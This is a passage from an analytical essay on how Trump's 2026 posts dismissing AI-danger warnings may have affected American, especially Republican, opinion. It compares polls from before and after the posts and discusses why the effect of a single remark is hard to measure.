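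The posts gave readers a much clearer political cue about AI warnings. Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. A loyal supporter could now dismiss the danger without knowing anything about AI, because he already had an opinion about the investigation and the impeachments.

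Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. AI leaders may sincerely believe the danger is real, but some of Trump's allies preferred another explanation. Fox News Radio's *They Say AI Could Destroy Humanity. Are They Lying?* (2026), the description of an episode of Will Cain's show, asks whether the warnings are "a coordinated effort to consolidate control". Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, and the other hosts of the *All In* podcast had suggested the previous week that the alarm was a "psyop" connected with the election and the threat from open-source AI.

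Trump's argument and the one on Fox don't fit together well, because regulation that ruined the big AI companies would be unlikely to give them control of the industry. But either argument gives a listener a reason to ignore the warning.

The Fox argument relies on the same distrust of AI companies that made earlier AI warnings persuasive. When Rogan attacked Altman in 2025, a suspicious listener could conclude that Altman was hiding the danger. In 2026 Altman was warning of the danger himself, and the same listener could conclude that he was exaggerating it to get rules that suited him. Rogan's audience had heard this theory of regulatory capture from Andreessen two years earlier. So distrust of AI companies doesn't reliably make people more worried about AI. Its effect may depend on whether the companies are warning of the danger or denying it.

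Others on the right disagreed with Trump. Amy Kremer's group, Humans First, campaigned to keep AI under human control, and Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, called for federal action, as Sanders did. According to ABC News, Musk was among the technology leaders who wanted more government oversight. Rogan added to this disagreement on the right in late September, when he compared the state of AI to *The Terminator*.

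### Polls from before and after the posts

Few of the September polls can show what people thought before Trump's posts. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) came out on the day of the posts. The *New York Times* and Siena released their poll the next morning (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), so most of the interviews must have taken place before the posts. Politico's poll, summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), appeared on September 16, and its interviews could have taken place before or after the posts.

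The first poll taken entirely after the posts is *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results. It should be read with some caution because it doesn't name the pollster, so nobody can check who wrote the questions or paid for them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe the AP-NORC poll that Labow also reported. The news agency Reuters and the pollster Ipsos ran the September poll in Lange's article and another in early October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) gives the October poll's main finding, and 商傳媒's Chinese-language article *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) gives the party figures.

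| Poll | Interviews | Result | Among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll | Published Sept. 14 | 57% say Trump has handled AI poorly | Not given |
| New York Times/Siena | Published Sept. 15 | 42% trust Republicans more on AI, 40% Democrats | Not given |
| Politico | Published Sept. 16 | 63% see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | Not given |
| *Trump and AI* | Sept. 15–16 | 76% put safety ahead of innovation | 73% |
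| Rasmussen Reports | Sept. 16–17 and 20 | 64% say government needs to regulate AI | Not given |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Sept. 17–20 | 55% say slowing AI down would be good | Not given |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | About half |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Sept. 30–Oct. 5 | 57% say Trump's administration isn't serious enough about AI risks | About a third |

Most people were worried about AI throughout these weeks, but the table shows little about whether opinions changed, because nearly every row comes from a different question. Rasmussen's figure rose by 3 points from March. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

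Trump's ratings on AI show how easily such comparisons mislead. Disapproval was 57% in the UMass poll, 52% in *Trump and AI* and 67% in the AP-NORC poll, but many people in the first two polls gave no clear opinion, which lowered those figures. Among those who gave one, 71% in the UMass poll and 73% in *Trump and AI* rated him badly, so his posts made no visible difference in the first two days. The higher AP-NORC figure may reflect a later change, or just a question that left less room for people to say they didn't know.

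### Which party voters trust on AI

Two polls published a week apart seem to conflict on which party voters trust more on AI. The Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 2 points, and Rothschild notes that AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led. Rasmussen Reports found that Democrats had a "significant advantage", though its public summary doesn't give the size.

The two polls disagree less than they seem to, because a 2-point lead is within the Times/Siena poll's margin of error. Trump's posts also came between the two sets of interviews, and could have reduced trust in Republicans somewhat among voters who were frightened of AI. The pollsters drew different samples and may have asked different questions, and either difference could produce a gap of several points.

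The answers a poll offers probably matter even more, because many voters don't have a favorite party on AI. In the Times/Siena poll, 82% picked a party. Only 38% did (20% Republicans, 18% Democrats) in an undated YouGov poll, *Party Handling of Issues*, which let people answer that the parties were about the same or that they weren't sure. In the AP-NORC poll, four in ten adults trusted neither party and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, leaving roughly two in ten for each party. A lead for either party in a poll that pushes people to choose may therefore reflect very weak preferences.

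This weak attachment was already visible in an NBC News poll from late February and early March, in which voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately (The Washington Times, 2026).

Rogan's listeners are mostly men and fairly young, and those two groups leaned in opposite directions in the Times/Siena breakdown. Men favored Republicans on AI by 14 points, while people under 30 favored Democrats by 32. His audience could therefore lean either way.

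### Whether Republicans followed Trump

Polls don't show Republicans turning against AI regulation after Trump's posts. In *Trump and AI*, a poll taken in the two days after the posts, only 18% of Republicans put innovation ahead of safety. 商傳媒 reports that by early October, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation of AI, close to the 58% who had told Annenberg over the summer that government had done too little.

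Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, more than half of the Republicans must have supported them, even if everyone else did.

In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of the job Trump was doing as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Most of the rest were unsure (42%), and just 18% disapproved, fewer than the 23% who disapproved of him overall. Republicans also disagreed about his priorities, with 42% saying he put innovation first and 28% saying he put safety first. Some people who like Trump and want safe AI probably assume that he wants it too, and a leader can't do much to change the minds of supporters who think he already agrees with them.

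This evidence has a serious gap because Trump denied that AI could take over the world, but the party figures are mostly about rules, which people have many other reasons to want. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 62% who worried that it could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. A Republican could believe Trump and still want regulation to protect his job. A pollster would need to have asked Republicans about the danger itself, in the same words before and after September 14, to check whether they followed Trump on it.

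A few results could mean that some Republicans followed Trump. Goddard reports that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead over China, which was Trump's main argument. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favorable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and early October, while unfavorable views fell from 51% to 45%. Republicans were more favorable than average, but they probably had been in September too. The Washington Times had reported in May that the parties' views of AI companies were about the same in 2024 but had since moved far apart, so a party gap in October isn't evidence that the September posts worked.

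### Why one remark is so hard to measure

The warnings Trump was answering were only a few days old and were probably changing opinions too. By September 20, 69% of adults said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to Lange. Suppose the warnings had raised Republican support for stricter rules from 58% to 66%, and Trump's posts had then lowered it to 61%. Comparing the summer with October would show a rise of 3 points, even though the posts had lowered support by 5 points.

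Other events came between the posts and the October polls. According to 商傳媒, Trump announced around the start of October that several large AI developers had voluntarily agreed to safety principles, including independent audits, with no stated penalty for breaking them. Some people answering the Reuters/Ipsos poll may have had that softer message in mind. The midterm campaign was also under way, and Rogan had added his own warning.

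Small samples make the problem worse. A poll of about 1,000 people might include 400 Republicans, and the difference between Republicans' answers in two such polls has a margin of error of about 7 points. An effect of 5 points could easily go unnoticed, even if nothing else had happened between the polls.

A pollster who was interviewing people every day that month could do better by comparing Republicans who answered on the weekend before the posts with Republicans who answered the same question on the Tuesday and Wednesday after. The warnings would affect both groups, though Amodei's essay was still spreading that weekend. Democrats would be a poor comparison group, because they may have become more worried about AI because Trump called it a hoax.

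Researchers could avoid these problems by showing Trump's post to a random half of a sample. This would overstate his influence in one respect, because many people never read his posts unless a study shows them one. Researchers could also show another random group a clip of Rogan's *Terminator* remarks and compare the two men's effects on the same kind of Republican.

### Trump's softer words in November

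Trump's message changed again within two months. He still opposed strong rules, but he no longer described AI's risks as something his enemies had made up. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

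This allows another rough test. If Republicans take their opinions of AI from Trump, more of them should have been willing to call the danger real in late November than in late September. But Trump may also have been moving toward his voters' views, since about six in ten Republicans already wanted stricter regulation before he said he didn't mind guardrails. In that case, his statements would end up closer to Republican opinion without his having persuaded anyone.
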